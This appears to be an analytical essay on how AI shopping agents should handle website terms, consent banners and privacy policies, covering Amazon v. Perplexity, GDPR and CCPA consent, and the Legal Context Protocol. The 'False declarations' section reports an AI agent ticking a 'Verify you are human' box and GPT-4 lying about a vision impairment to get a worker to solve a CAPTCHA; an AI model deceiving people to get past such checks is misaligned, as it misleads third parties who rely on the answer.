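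The argument from loyalty is that an assistant shouldn't treat an instruction to finish a task as permission to accept terms the client would reject. A client who says "Book me a room for under €300" hasn't made a decision about late-arrival charges. Mill's example of an unsafe bridge supports this argument. If a man is about to step onto the bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, Mill thought that others should warn him and leave the choice to him.

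The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Loyalty justifies holding back while the client doesn't know about the clause. Once she knows, respect for her autonomy means the agent should follow her decision. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish two kinds of consent. The first merely satisfies an institution's rules. In the second, a person who understands a proposal, and is free from others' control, authorises it. Most clicks on "I agree" are consent of the first kind, but a client who says "accept anyway" after a clear warning has given the second.

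### What lawyers and brokers may refuse

Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, a lawyer must accept the client's decision about whether to settle a case, even if the decision is foolish. The lawyer may withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, and must not help with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. European investment brokers follow a similar procedure but have less room to refuse on moral grounds. When a customer orders a complex product without taking advice, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets requires the broker to check whether the customer knows enough to understand it and to warn her if she doesn't. The broker may then carry out the order.

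AI agents could follow the same pattern of warning and then obeying. The rules on withdrawal are also useful. A lawyer who drops a client must give reasonable notice, hand over the client's papers and allow time to find another lawyer. An agent that stops halfway through a checkout should tell the client which clause it refused, and leave the basket and half-completed form for her to finish.

The comparison with lawyers fails because a client refused by one agent may be unable to find another that will accept the terms. A client whose lawyer withdraws on grounds of conscience can choose among thousands of others, who may not share the objection. If a few companies supply most agents and adopt the same policy, they could make a lawful clause impossible to accept through any agent. They would then be regulating contracts without authority from a legislature. A provider could also refuse a competitor's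 terms and claim to be protecting the client. For both reasons, providers should ensure that agents rarely refuse after a clear instruction, and should publish the grounds for refusal in advance.

### A harsh but lawful fee

Suppose an agent finds a gym that costs €40 a month and charges €200 to anyone who leaves in the first year. A similar gym costs €60 a month and lets members leave at any time. If the client stays a full year, the first gym saves her €240. If she leaves after three months, it costs her €140 more than the second. If those are the only two possibilities, the first gym costs less on average unless she is more than 63 per cent likely to leave early.

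The client knows more about that chance than the agent does, so the agent should describe the fee and then follow her instruction. She may still be wrong about herself. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) found that members of three American health clubs who chose a monthly contract of over $70 went about 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. This is good evidence that people overestimate how often they will exercise. But the agent can tell the client about it in one sentence, so it justifies a better warning rather than a refusal.

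The agent also has to accept the client's answer as final. Asking the client to confirm once more may be sensible before a large and irreversible payment. But an agent that asks the same question four times, in increasingly alarming words, is refusing the terms by wearing the client down.

### "Accept everything"

In a harder version of the Lisbon booking, the client types "book it and accept everything" and goes to bed. The agent then finds the late-arrival charge. Her words literally cover the charge, but she wrote them before she knew about it, and she probably meant that she didn't want questions about cookies and privacy policies.

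Law firms face a similar problem when they ask clients to consent in advance to future conflicts of interest. According to the official comments on the Model Rules, a general, open-ended consent will ordinarily be ineffective, because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. Consent is more likely to be effective if the client regularly uses legal services and has had independent advice. By analogy, an instruction to "accept everything" should count for more from a purchasing manager who places forty orders a week than from a tourist.

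The outcome she was trying to avoid also matters. If she says, "Accept everything, even if the terms are awful, because I must have a room tonight," her instruction does cover the charge, because she has already considered that the terms might be bad and decided that having nowhere to sleep would be worse. The Restatement's duty to report also allows a client to tell her agent that she doesn't want to hear about terms.

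If her meaning is unclear and the agent can't wake her, it should look for a choice she can undo. It might book a refundable room, or a similarly priced hotel that doesn't have the charge. If only one room is left in the city, the agent should probably take it, because a possible €500 charge is less serious than definitely spending the night at the airport.

### Terms that harm other people

Suppose an app will not open an account unless the client uploads her phone's contact list. Her autonomy allows her to accept risks to herself, but she can't waive the privacy of the 300 people on the list. An agent that refuses to upload the list in order to protect their privacy is not being paternalistic, because it isn't refusing for her own good.

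In 2017 a family court in Bad Hersfeld, Germany, ordered a mother to get written permission from everyone in her son's address book because he used WhatsApp, which regularly copied the contacts on his phone to the company. The court held that people who allow this without their contacts' permission commit a civil wrong against them. The case shows that accepting an app's terms can expose a client to a claim, though one local court's ruling does not settle the law.

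Professional ethics is of limited help here. The Model Rules forbid lawyers to use methods that violate other people's legal rights, but a lawyer may lawfully evict a client's tenant or bankrupt a client's competitor. Those opponents at least know about the case and can defend themselves, whereas the people in an address book don't know that it is being uploaded.

If an app works without the client's contact list, the agent should first decline to upload it. If the app needs contacts, the agent can offer to enter the one or two that the client needs. If the client still insists on uploading the whole list, the agent's decision should depend on how much harm the upload could do and whether the law protects the people listed. Sharing relatives' phone numbers is a minor matter, and many people do it every week. But a therapist's list of patients is confidential, so the agent should refuse to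 upload it whatever the therapist says.

### False declarations

Some sites ask visitors to confirm that they are human. An agent that ticks the box makes a false statement, even if its client told it to. In July 2025 Benj Edwards reported in *Ars Technica* that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had clicked a box labelled "Verify you are human" while explaining that the step was necessary to prove it was not a bot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) describes an earlier test in which the model, with researchers carrying out some of its steps, asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

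Under the Model Rules, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, even if the client wants him to. The same limit suits AI agents. It barely burdens the client, because she can truthfully tick a box confirming that she is human, and it protects others who rely on the answer. A ticket seller, for example, may use it to stop one buyer's software from taking 500 seats. A 2016 US federal law prohibits getting around such controls to evade ticket limits.

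It is less obvious that an agent lies when it ticks "I have read and agree to the terms". If the agent is a tool, the declaration is the client's, and it is false when the client hasn't read the terms, even if the agent read every word. But hardly anyone who drafts such a declaration believes it. Thomas Carson argues in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that a statement is a lie only if the speaker guarantees its truth, and it is doubtful that anyone ticking this box does. German lawmakers distrusted such declarations enough to invalidate standard terms that shift the burden of proof by making customers confirm facts.

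An agent can reasonably tick an ordinary "I have read and agree" box after it has read the document and reported anything important to its client. It should not do so when somebody will rely on the declaration, as with an investment risk warning or a consent form for surgery. These forms are meant to ensure that a particular person has understood a danger, so only that person can complete them.

### Terms that forbid agents

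The hardest clause for an agent to accept is one that bans agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026), which argues for a client's right to use an agent, lists Amazon, LinkedIn, eBay and the *New York Times* among the companies whose terms restrict automated access. Suppose the Lisbon site's terms include the clause "You will not use automated means on this site." An agent that ticks the box to accept those terms breaks them by doing so.

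Ticking the box to accept terms that bar automated agents also resembles making a false declaration. American law treats a promise as fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it, and an agent that plans to continue through the checkout does not intend to keep this one. A human assistant would not have this problem, because the ban would not apply to him.

A client with an existing account may have accepted a ban on agents herself, and sincerely, years ago. Sending an agent now breaks the contract but involves no new promise. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. Many philosophers disagree, but lawyers do help clients break contracts, since the rule against assisting crime and fraud doesn't extend to ordinary breaches. An agent that followed the same rule could let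 the client decide whether to risk her account. Amazon's case against Perplexity began with a different question, whether the company that supplies the agent breaks a law against hacking.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the client's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet did neither and that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. After complaints and technical blocks failed, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both of which prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

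Amazon would have had difficulty suing Perplexity for breach of contract. According to Perplexity's appeal brief, as reported in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back Amazon's hacking claim targets regular browser users*, Amazon had acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind only its own users and that Perplexity was not a party to them.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, and in her view a client's permission was not enough. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold eight days later.

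On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the client's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do on the page, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the client "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help. They reasoned that the hacking law applies only to persons and that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. They resolved doubts against liability because the law also carries criminal penalties, and partly because Amazon's theory might have made its own customers criminals.

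The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it. But it viewed the assistant as the client's tool, and on that view the assistant's click on "I agree" would also look like the client's own act.

The Ninth Circuit's decision helped Perplexity by making the client responsible. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Goldman quotes a footnote in which the judges left Amazon free to control access through the terms its users accept. He asks what the decision means for those users, and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. Amazon seems unlikely to sue individual shoppers, but it could easily close their accounts. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access.

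Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, that month. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted.

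At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about conduct by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on which computer contacts Amazon, so the result could be different if the assistant works differently on phones. No court has yet decided whether a customer who shops through an agent is liable for breaking Amazon's terms.

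### A right to delegate, or a right to exclude?

Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, because the agent is only a means for the client to exercise a right she already has. In their view, existing rules date from when most bots copied data or sent spam for somebody else's profit, and they fit badly when software does what its client could do by hand. A site that blocks all automation also blocks agents that would compare prices, cancel subscriptions or contest unfair charges.

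The client's right to use a site comes from the same contract that restricts it. A gym can sell a membership that only the named member may use, and nobody thinks she has a right to send her brother. If Amazon offers accounts only to people who do their own shopping, its customers have no wider right to pass on to an agent. The argument works only if there is some reason why a site may not impose that restriction.

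Pattison and colleagues propose a principle of proportional restriction, under which sites should limit agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. In return, agents should identify themselves and say whom they act for. Sites should also disclose how they treat agents instead of secretly blocking or slowing them.

Some of Amazon's reasons for excluding agents are better than others. It told reporters that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, which would be a serious security risk. Meta replies that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents don't identify themselves, which makes fraud harder to detect. Requiring them to identify themselves could solve that problem. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised recommendations is weaker, because a customer who sends an agent may be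 trying to avoid them. Perplexity has said that Amazon's real concern is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

Advertising is a better reason for sites that have little other income. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. A newspaper that offers free articles in exchange for readers' attention gets nothing when an agent reads them and shows the client a summary. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, supported the opposing side, Perplexity.

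Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app runs its own marketplace, whereas Muse uses the client's existing account. The client is more like a customer who gives a friend her shopping list. Goldman sees drawbacks either way. If sites can easily enforce such bans, people may face legal claims for ordinary browsing unless they check that they have permission to visit each site. If enforcement is difficult, sites lose a power they need against hostile traffic, though he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

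In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat the dispute as a question of who should control how a client uses her account. Their economic model shows what goes wrong if either side has complete control. Suppose, for example, that a provider must spend $6 million to adapt its agent to a large site, and the result is worth $10 million. If the site can block the agent afterwards, it can demand half of that value to keep access open. The remaining $5 million doesn't cover the provider's cost, so it never adapts the agent, and $4 million in potential benefit is lost.

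An unconditional right for agents creates the opposite problem. If a precaution costs the provider $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm, but only $500,000 of that harm would fall on the provider, the provider has no financial reason to take it. The site, its other users and third parties then bear the other $2.5 million.

Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation. A site could not turn away an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards for security, data use, request rates and record-keeping, and if the client could cancel its access at any time. Sites could still block all other agents, including those that defeat CAPTCHAs or expose other people's data. Zhang and Xu also accept that platform control may be better where third-party privacy matters most, as on a social network. Their simulations support certified delegation, but use assumed values and do not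 estimate the effects on any real site. Much would depend on who issued the certificates, since large sites could set standards that only their partners could afford to meet.

This compromise is more convincing than either a general right to automate or an unlimited right to exclude, but it would need legislation or agreement between sites and providers. Until then, an agent that is opening a new account and finds that the terms ban agents should not accept them. It can hand the page to the client, who may accept the terms and use the site herself, or it can look for another supplier. If she already has an account, the agent should tell her that she could lose it. If she decides that the time saved is worth that risk, the agent may go ahead, as long as it doesn't pretend to be her.

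## Can an agent consent to data sharing for its client?

When the agent in the Lisbon booking clicked "Accept all" on the cookie banner, it appeared to consent for the client to advertisers' use of her data. Contract law would probably bind her to an ordinary booking condition accepted in the same way, because it protects the other side's reasonable interpretation of a click. But under EU and UK data protection law, consent depends on the client's own choice. An agent that accepts cookies only to clear the banner has very probably not given valid consent for her. The consent is more likely to be valid if the agent is carrying out a choice she made earlier, and any agent can refuse consent for her.

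The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in amended form after leaving the EU, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person the data are about, can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Separate rules on cookies require the same standard of consent before a site stores or reads most non-essential information on a visitor's device.

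The company has to prove that the person consented. In *Orange Romania* (2020), a phone company relied on signed contracts stating that customers agreed to have their identity documents copied, but its sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customers signed. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a contract did not prove consent. In *L'Estrange*, by contrast, the café owner lost her case because of her signature alone.

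### Testing the agent's click

Suppose another client told her agent in March, "Let sites count their visitors, but refuse advertising cookies." In June the agent encounters a cookie banner and follows that instruction. Her situation differs from the Lisbon client's on nearly every condition.

Consent must be **unambiguous**, which means the person must make a statement or take some clear action. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a box the site had already ticked was not enough, because nobody could tell whether a user who left it alone had meant to agree. Pressing "Accept all" is an action, but the Lisbon client asked only for a room, so the click is evidence only that a banner was in the agent's way. The site could still argue that she acted through a tool she had chosen. The client with the March instruction did state her wishes, and the agent passed them on.

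Consent must be **freely given**, which means the person can refuse without suffering for it. If "Accept all" were the only way into the travel site, a human visitor's consent would generally be invalid too. If there was a "Reject all" button beside it, the agent had a free choice, but the client didn't. The March client decided before any site could pressure her, which arguably makes her choice freer than most clicks on banners.

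Consent must be **specific**, meaning that it must relate to particular purposes. Regulators tolerate "Accept all" buttons where visitors can also choose each purpose separately, but this assumes that the visitor wants to accept everything. The March instruction treats counting visitors and advertising as separate purposes.

Consent must be **informed**, which means the person must at least know who will use her data and for what. The Lisbon client saw none of the banner, even if her agent processed every word of it. The argument for treating the agent's reading as hers is weaker here than in contract law, because this condition protects her understanding rather than the site's expectations. The March instruction is also weakest on this condition, because the client could not have known then which companies would count visitors on a site her agent had not yet found.

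In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted that people might consent through browser settings. It wanted the settings to distinguish between purposes and the accompanying information to name the companies responsible. By the same standard, telling an agent to accept visitor counting in general is probably too vague, but telling it to accept visitor counting from a named newspaper might be enough.

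A client can't withdraw consent that she doesn't know about, so the agent must report what it accepted. Where the agent runs also matters, because if it browses from its provider's computers, the cookies are stored there and may disappear when the session ends. But if the agent has logged in to the client's account, the site can link what it learns to her.

A refusal doesn't have to meet any of these conditions, because the site may not set advertising cookies without valid consent, whether or not the client's refusal was informed. An agent in Europe should therefore press "Reject all" by default, and ask the client only if this disables something she needs. It should let her decide whether to consent to the use of her health data, because the GDPR requires such consent to be explicit.

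### Representatives and messengers

The GDPR doesn't say whether an adult can appoint someone else to consent for them. It provides for consent by another person only for children. A parent must give or authorise consent to online services if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. German lawyers disagree about whether adults may use a representative. One argument for allowing it is that people already appoint representatives for more serious decisions, such as medical treatment. But software can't be a representative, because a representative is a person who decides for someone else.

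German contract law also recognises messengers, who only deliver someone else's decision. The agent with the March instruction resembles a messenger, but the agent in Lisbon had no decision about advertising to deliver. Rida, writing about contracts, similarly calls an agent a means of expressing a person's will, and adds that the agent may fail to express that will.

Some laws already allow software to communicate a person's consent. A 2011 amendment to the UK's cookie regulations let subscribers signify consent through their browser's controls or by "using another application or programme". Since April 2025, German rules have let officially recognised services store people's cookie choices and pass them on to websites, although the sites can decline to take part.

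Data protection authorities do not appear to have ruled on whether an AI agent's click is valid consent. They have mostly addressed the organisations behind agents. In a January 2026 report, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or use. The Dutch authority warned in February against running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on computers that hold sensitive data. It can be hard to work out who is responsible. Jenkins and colleagues note that the law gives duties to particular roles, and that these roles fit poorly when one task involves a model, plug-ins and other services from different suppliers.

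### When the click changes nothing

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. The Lisbon hotel needs the client's name to perform its contract with her. It also has a legal obligation to report foreign guests to the Portuguese authorities. The travel site has a legitimate interest in checking her payment for fraud, and may do so as long as her own interests don't outweigh it. These three uses of her data would happen whether the agent pressed "Accept all" or "Reject all".

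The line under "Create account" about agreeing to the Privacy Policy changes little. In Europe, a privacy policy is mainly a notice that the law requires the company to give. If the company lacks a legal ground for using the client's data, a click on "Create account" doesn't supply one, because a request for consent must be clearly separate from other matters. The client has an absolute right to stop the use of her data for direct marketing, and a qualified right to object to other uses that rest on legitimate interests. A standing instruction to the agent to send these objections could protect her more than careful handling of consent banners.

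More uses of personal data may be allowed without consent. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop and run AI systems (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb criticizes the provision because it would apply to people who had never been an AI company's customers, and to posts they wrote decades ago. An agent could not prevent this use of its client's data by refusing cookies, though it could send an objection.

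### Opting out in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and a business there usually needs no consent to collect ordinary data about adult customers. But under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can tell a business to stop selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising.

Californians can have an "authorised agent" opt out of data sharing for them. The state's regulations define an authorised agent as a natural person or a business entity, so an AI agent cannot be one, but the company that provides it can. The business that receives the request may ask to see the client's signed permission. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, already sends such requests for people through its app, Permission Slip.

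The Act is stricter about who may agree. Its definition of consent mentions the consumer, her legal guardian, a conservator and a person with her power of attorney, and it excludes acceptance of broad terms of use. A consumer in California can therefore delegate refusal much more easily than agreement, and the GDPR's conditions lead to roughly the same result.

An agent can also refuse data sharing without contacting each company. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that attaches a signal to every page request, and California requires businesses to treat that signal as an opt-out. In 2022, the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring the signal. From January 2027, browser makers must offer Californians such a setting.

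The client's browser setting does not apply to an agent that runs on its provider's computers, so the provider has to switch the signal on there too. An agent might also send the signal and then press "Accept all". In that case, California's regulations generally require the business to honour the opt-out, but allow it to notify the consumer of the conflict and ask for her consent. The signal can only express refusal, not a preference such as the March client's, which allowed some uses and not others.

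### A European signal, for now struck out

The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have created a fuller signal. Its Article 88b would have required websites and apps to let people give or refuse consent by automated, machine-readable means. According to McDermott's *EU proposes major GDPR and Data Act reforms*, browser makers would have had matching duties. A client could have set her preferences once, and sites would have had to respect them when her agent visited.

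Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the negotiating position member states agreed on 21 October 2026 deletes Article 88b. The position lists six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. An agent would then face fewer consent banners, but only if the site can recognise the returning client, which is doubtful if the agent starts each task with an empty browser.

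None of this is law, and the European Parliament could still try to restore the signal. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) had urged the member states to keep the signal, as one of the few parts of the package that would simplify life for consumers. The European Publishers Council's *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) welcomed its removal, because the signal would have given browser makers more control over publishers' relationships with their readers. That worry is reasonable, since whoever designs the settings can influence what people choose. But according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, Google, which makes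 the most widely used browser, played a central role in lobbying against the signal. Google earns most of its money from advertising and could lose more from refusals than it would gain from that control.

Even with Article 88b, a signal refusing consent would have worked at once, but one giving consent would have raised the question of what the client knew when she set it.

### Terms that the client offers

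IEEE 7012, a 2025 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, reverses the usual roles by having the person's software offer the site a short set of privacy terms, which the site's software accepts or declines. She chooses the terms from a small public list maintained by an independent non-profit, much as photographers choose a Creative Commons licence. One set might allow the site to use her data only to provide the service she requested.

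This suits AI agents well because the client can read and understand a page of standard terms once, and the agent then acts as her messenger on every site. A site that accepts terms limiting its use of her data to providing the service has promised not to use the data for advertising, so it doesn't need her consent for that.

Getting sites to accept the client's terms is difficult. No law requires them to respond, and sites that depend on targeted advertising have little reason to. An earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed because most sites ignored it, and the group standardising it closed in 2019. The client therefore needs to give her agent a second instruction for sites that decline her terms, such as "continue, but reject all optional cookies".

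### Are privacy policies contracts at all?

American courts generally treat a privacy policy as part of a contract if the user had notice of it and assented. *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy* (Kar and Yu, 2025) argues that this has let companies take control of personal data without real agreement. Kar and Yu say that courts made a series of small adjustments to fit online forms into contract law and ended up changing what "agreement" meant, which they call a "paradigm slip". They consider text that one side imposes and the other never takes in to be only "pseudo-contract", a term from Kar's earlier work with Margaret Jane Radin.

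Kar and Yu would have a court first decide whether the parties made a contract and then consider each disputed passage of the privacy policy separately, rather than throw out every policy. The judge would imagine the transaction as a conversation between two people trying to reach an agreement, and ask whether the passage could plausibly have been part of that conversation. The test draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people who are cooperating say no more than they need to and try to be clear.

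Kar and Yu use the *New York Times* as an example. Its site told readers that by pressing "Continue" they agreed to its terms and acknowledged its privacy policy. The terms ran to nearly 8,700 words and the policy to nearly 11,000. At 150 words a minute, reading both aloud would take over two hours, and nobody would listen to that to see one article. Kar and Yu would accept that a reader who types in her email address agrees to its use for logging in. They would not enforce the passages about tracking what she reads, using machine learning to draw inferences about her, and passing her data to other companies.

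The paper answers the objection that businesses need these documents by arguing that most of the policy has no contractual function. About 1,395 words only restate legal rules, and another 340 give contact details. The newspaper could still get permission for tracking by asking for it separately and clearly.

An AI agent complicates the imagined conversation because it can process the policy for a client who has no idea what it contains. Kar and Yu's test is about a meaning that both parties share, and the client would share it only if the agent described the tracking to her and she agreed. A drafter might say that 11,000 words was a reasonable length because the agent can process them in seconds, but the client would not know any more about the policy as a result.

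Their proposal also has a limit that using agents does not remove. If a court refuses to enforce a clause, the company loses the permission that clause gave it, but a company needs permission only for things that some other law restricts. So European readers have more protection than American ones, even if American courts adopt the test.

### Agents that say no, and who builds them

In their response, *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) agree with Kar and Yu but expect that companies would then replace the long policies with short, plain requests for the same data. People would still not want to read the requests, and would pass the job to AI.

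Pasquale and Carter use the term "automated consumer agent" for software that would consent to data sharing for a client. Its main job would be to reject objectionable terms, since few companies will negotiate with one customer. The client would describe her views on privacy in a short interview, and the agent would infer from her answers what she would accept. Pasquale and Carter compare this to "Five Wishes", an American form on which people record the care they want at the end of their lives. But consent that the agent extrapolated from an interview would not satisfy the GDPR.

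They worry first about who will supply these agents. Consumer groups might build honest ones, but companies that depend on data could build their own and promote them more heavily. Those companies' agents might play down the risks of a bad term, or collect the client's data themselves while claiming to need it to explain policies. App stores could rank lenient agents above strict ones, much as search engines have made paid results harder to tell from the rest. If the companies that want the data control the tools for refusing to share it, private companies will in effect be making privacy policy.

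Pasquale and Carter suggest licensing agents, imposing a duty of loyalty on them, or having governments build or subsidise some. They are less hopeful about the European Law Institute's proposal to disclose conflicts of interest, because people who won't read privacy terms may not read disclosures either. Licensing would address this better, but it could burden the small non-profit developers they hope to encourage.

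A bargain can be unequal even if each agent is loyal to its client. Suppose a banking app offers $5 to anyone who lets it track their activity in all their other apps. If a client values the harm to herself at $2, her agent should accept. If a million people do the same, the bank pays $5 million for a database that might earn it $60 million, so nearly all the gain would go to the bank.

Pasquale and Carter would therefore consider requiring companies to pay people at least 66 per cent of the expected value of their data, or the same share in royalties. In the example, the bank would owe about $40 million. They present the figure as a starting point and expect companies to hire experts to value the data as low as possible. Higher payments might also lead poorer people to give up the most privacy, a problem that no division of the proceeds would fix.

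Pasquale and Carter regard consumer agents as second best to strong regulation, which they think is unlikely at the federal level. Agents would also need some legal help, because refusing a request does little for the client if the company can respond by closing her account. California already forbids businesses to penalise people for using their rights under its privacy law. Pasquale and Carter would extend that protection to stop companies from cutting off existing customers whose agents decline new requests for data.

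## How can the terms an agent accepted be recorded and proved?

Suppose the client in Lisbon reaches her hotel after midnight and gets a bill for €500. The booking conditions on the travel site now include a late-arrival charge, but her agent reported none when it booked the room. She suspects that the site added the charge later, and the site's owner insists that it was always there. To settle the argument, someone must show which version the site offered on the day of the booking, which documents the agent retrieved and what the client had allowed it to accept. Quite possibly nobody can, because the site may have overwritten the old page and the agent may have finished its session without saving anything.

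People who make contracts themselves usually leave messages, drafts and memories behind, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026). The association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private arbitration, warns that agents may leave a partial record, two conflicting records or none. PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. She has approved a budget, but often nobody recorded whether she also approved the non-refundable fare and the insurance the agent chose within it.

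### The Legal Context Protocol

On 24 June 2026 the AAA and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol. It is a free standard for publishing terms where agents can find them and for proving later which terms applied. Version 1.4 of the specification, a preview draft released before the launch, requires only a small file called legal-context.json at a fixed place on the seller's site.

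That file needs only one entry, the address of the terms. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires the terms to be a separate file that anyone can download, not a section of a web page. An agent can then look in the same place on every site instead of searching for a link.

The seller can add a hash of the terms, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The protocol uses SHA-256, a common method that reduces a document of any length to 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash, so the hash identifies one exact version. The document cannot be recovered from the hash, so somebody still has to keep a copy.

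When the seller uses a hash, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The seller's offer quotes the hash.
2. The agent downloads the terms, calculates the hash itself and stops if the two differ.
3. The agent saves a copy of the terms and, if the seller requires it, signs an acceptance.
4. The agent pays, and the seller's receipt repeats the hash.

*Transaction-Time Verification*, an earlier draft of the Agent Legal Context standard, explains that the agent should check the terms just before it pays, not when it first finds the site, because the seller could change them in between.

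### One purchase at four levels

The protocol has four levels, each with a fuller record than the last. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* illustrates them with a company whose purchasing agent buys from an online service, starting with a single request for at most $10 and ending with a commitment to spend $25,000 a year. To compare the levels on the same purchase, suppose the agent makes the $25,000 commitment, the company leaves after six months, and the seller demands a $5,000 cancellation fee that nobody at the company has heard of.

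At Level 1, the seller publishes only the address of its terms. The agent downloads them and keeps a copy. The company can later produce a copy that contains no cancellation fee, but the seller can reply that the company altered it or saved the wrong document. The receipt doesn't connect the purchase to either party's version of the terms.

Level 2 of the Legal Context Protocol adds the hash. If the seller now produces terms that include the fee, anyone can calculate their hash and compare it with the one on the receipt. For this to work, Level 2 requires the seller to serve an identical file every time, without inserting the customer's name or the date. A match shows which document the seller offered, but not that anyone at the company agreed to it. The hash covers only that file, so if the terms refer to a separate price list, the seller could add the fee there without changing the hash.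 The hash also has no date, although an independent timestamping service can supply one.

At Level 3, the agent uses a secret digital key to sign the hash, the details of the deal and the time. The company in the example requires human approval for commitments above $10,000, so a person reviews the terms before the agent signs. The company would then find it very hard to deny that it accepted the document. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* claims that such a signature "cannot be repudiated", which is too strong. According to the protocol's *Security Considerations*, anyone who obtains the key can make commitments in the company's name. An agent might also show the reviewer a summary and then sign the hash of a different document, so the specification requires the agent to show the reviewer exactly the file whose hash it signs.

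Level 4 adds a way to complain. The seller in the example names the AAA's commercial arbitration rules, New York as the jurisdiction, a contact address and a returns process. The arbitration clause has its own hash, so an arbitrator can check its wording too. The company now knows where to contest the fee, but it could still lose. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges that consumer protection law can override the terms, however good the record is.

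The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has an interest in Level 4 because it charges for administering arbitrations. In its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* (2026), AAA president Bridget McCormack describes the organization as a neutral convener and notes that sellers do not have to name any dispute body. A buyer can also tell its agent to reject sellers whose arbitration rules the buyer dislikes.

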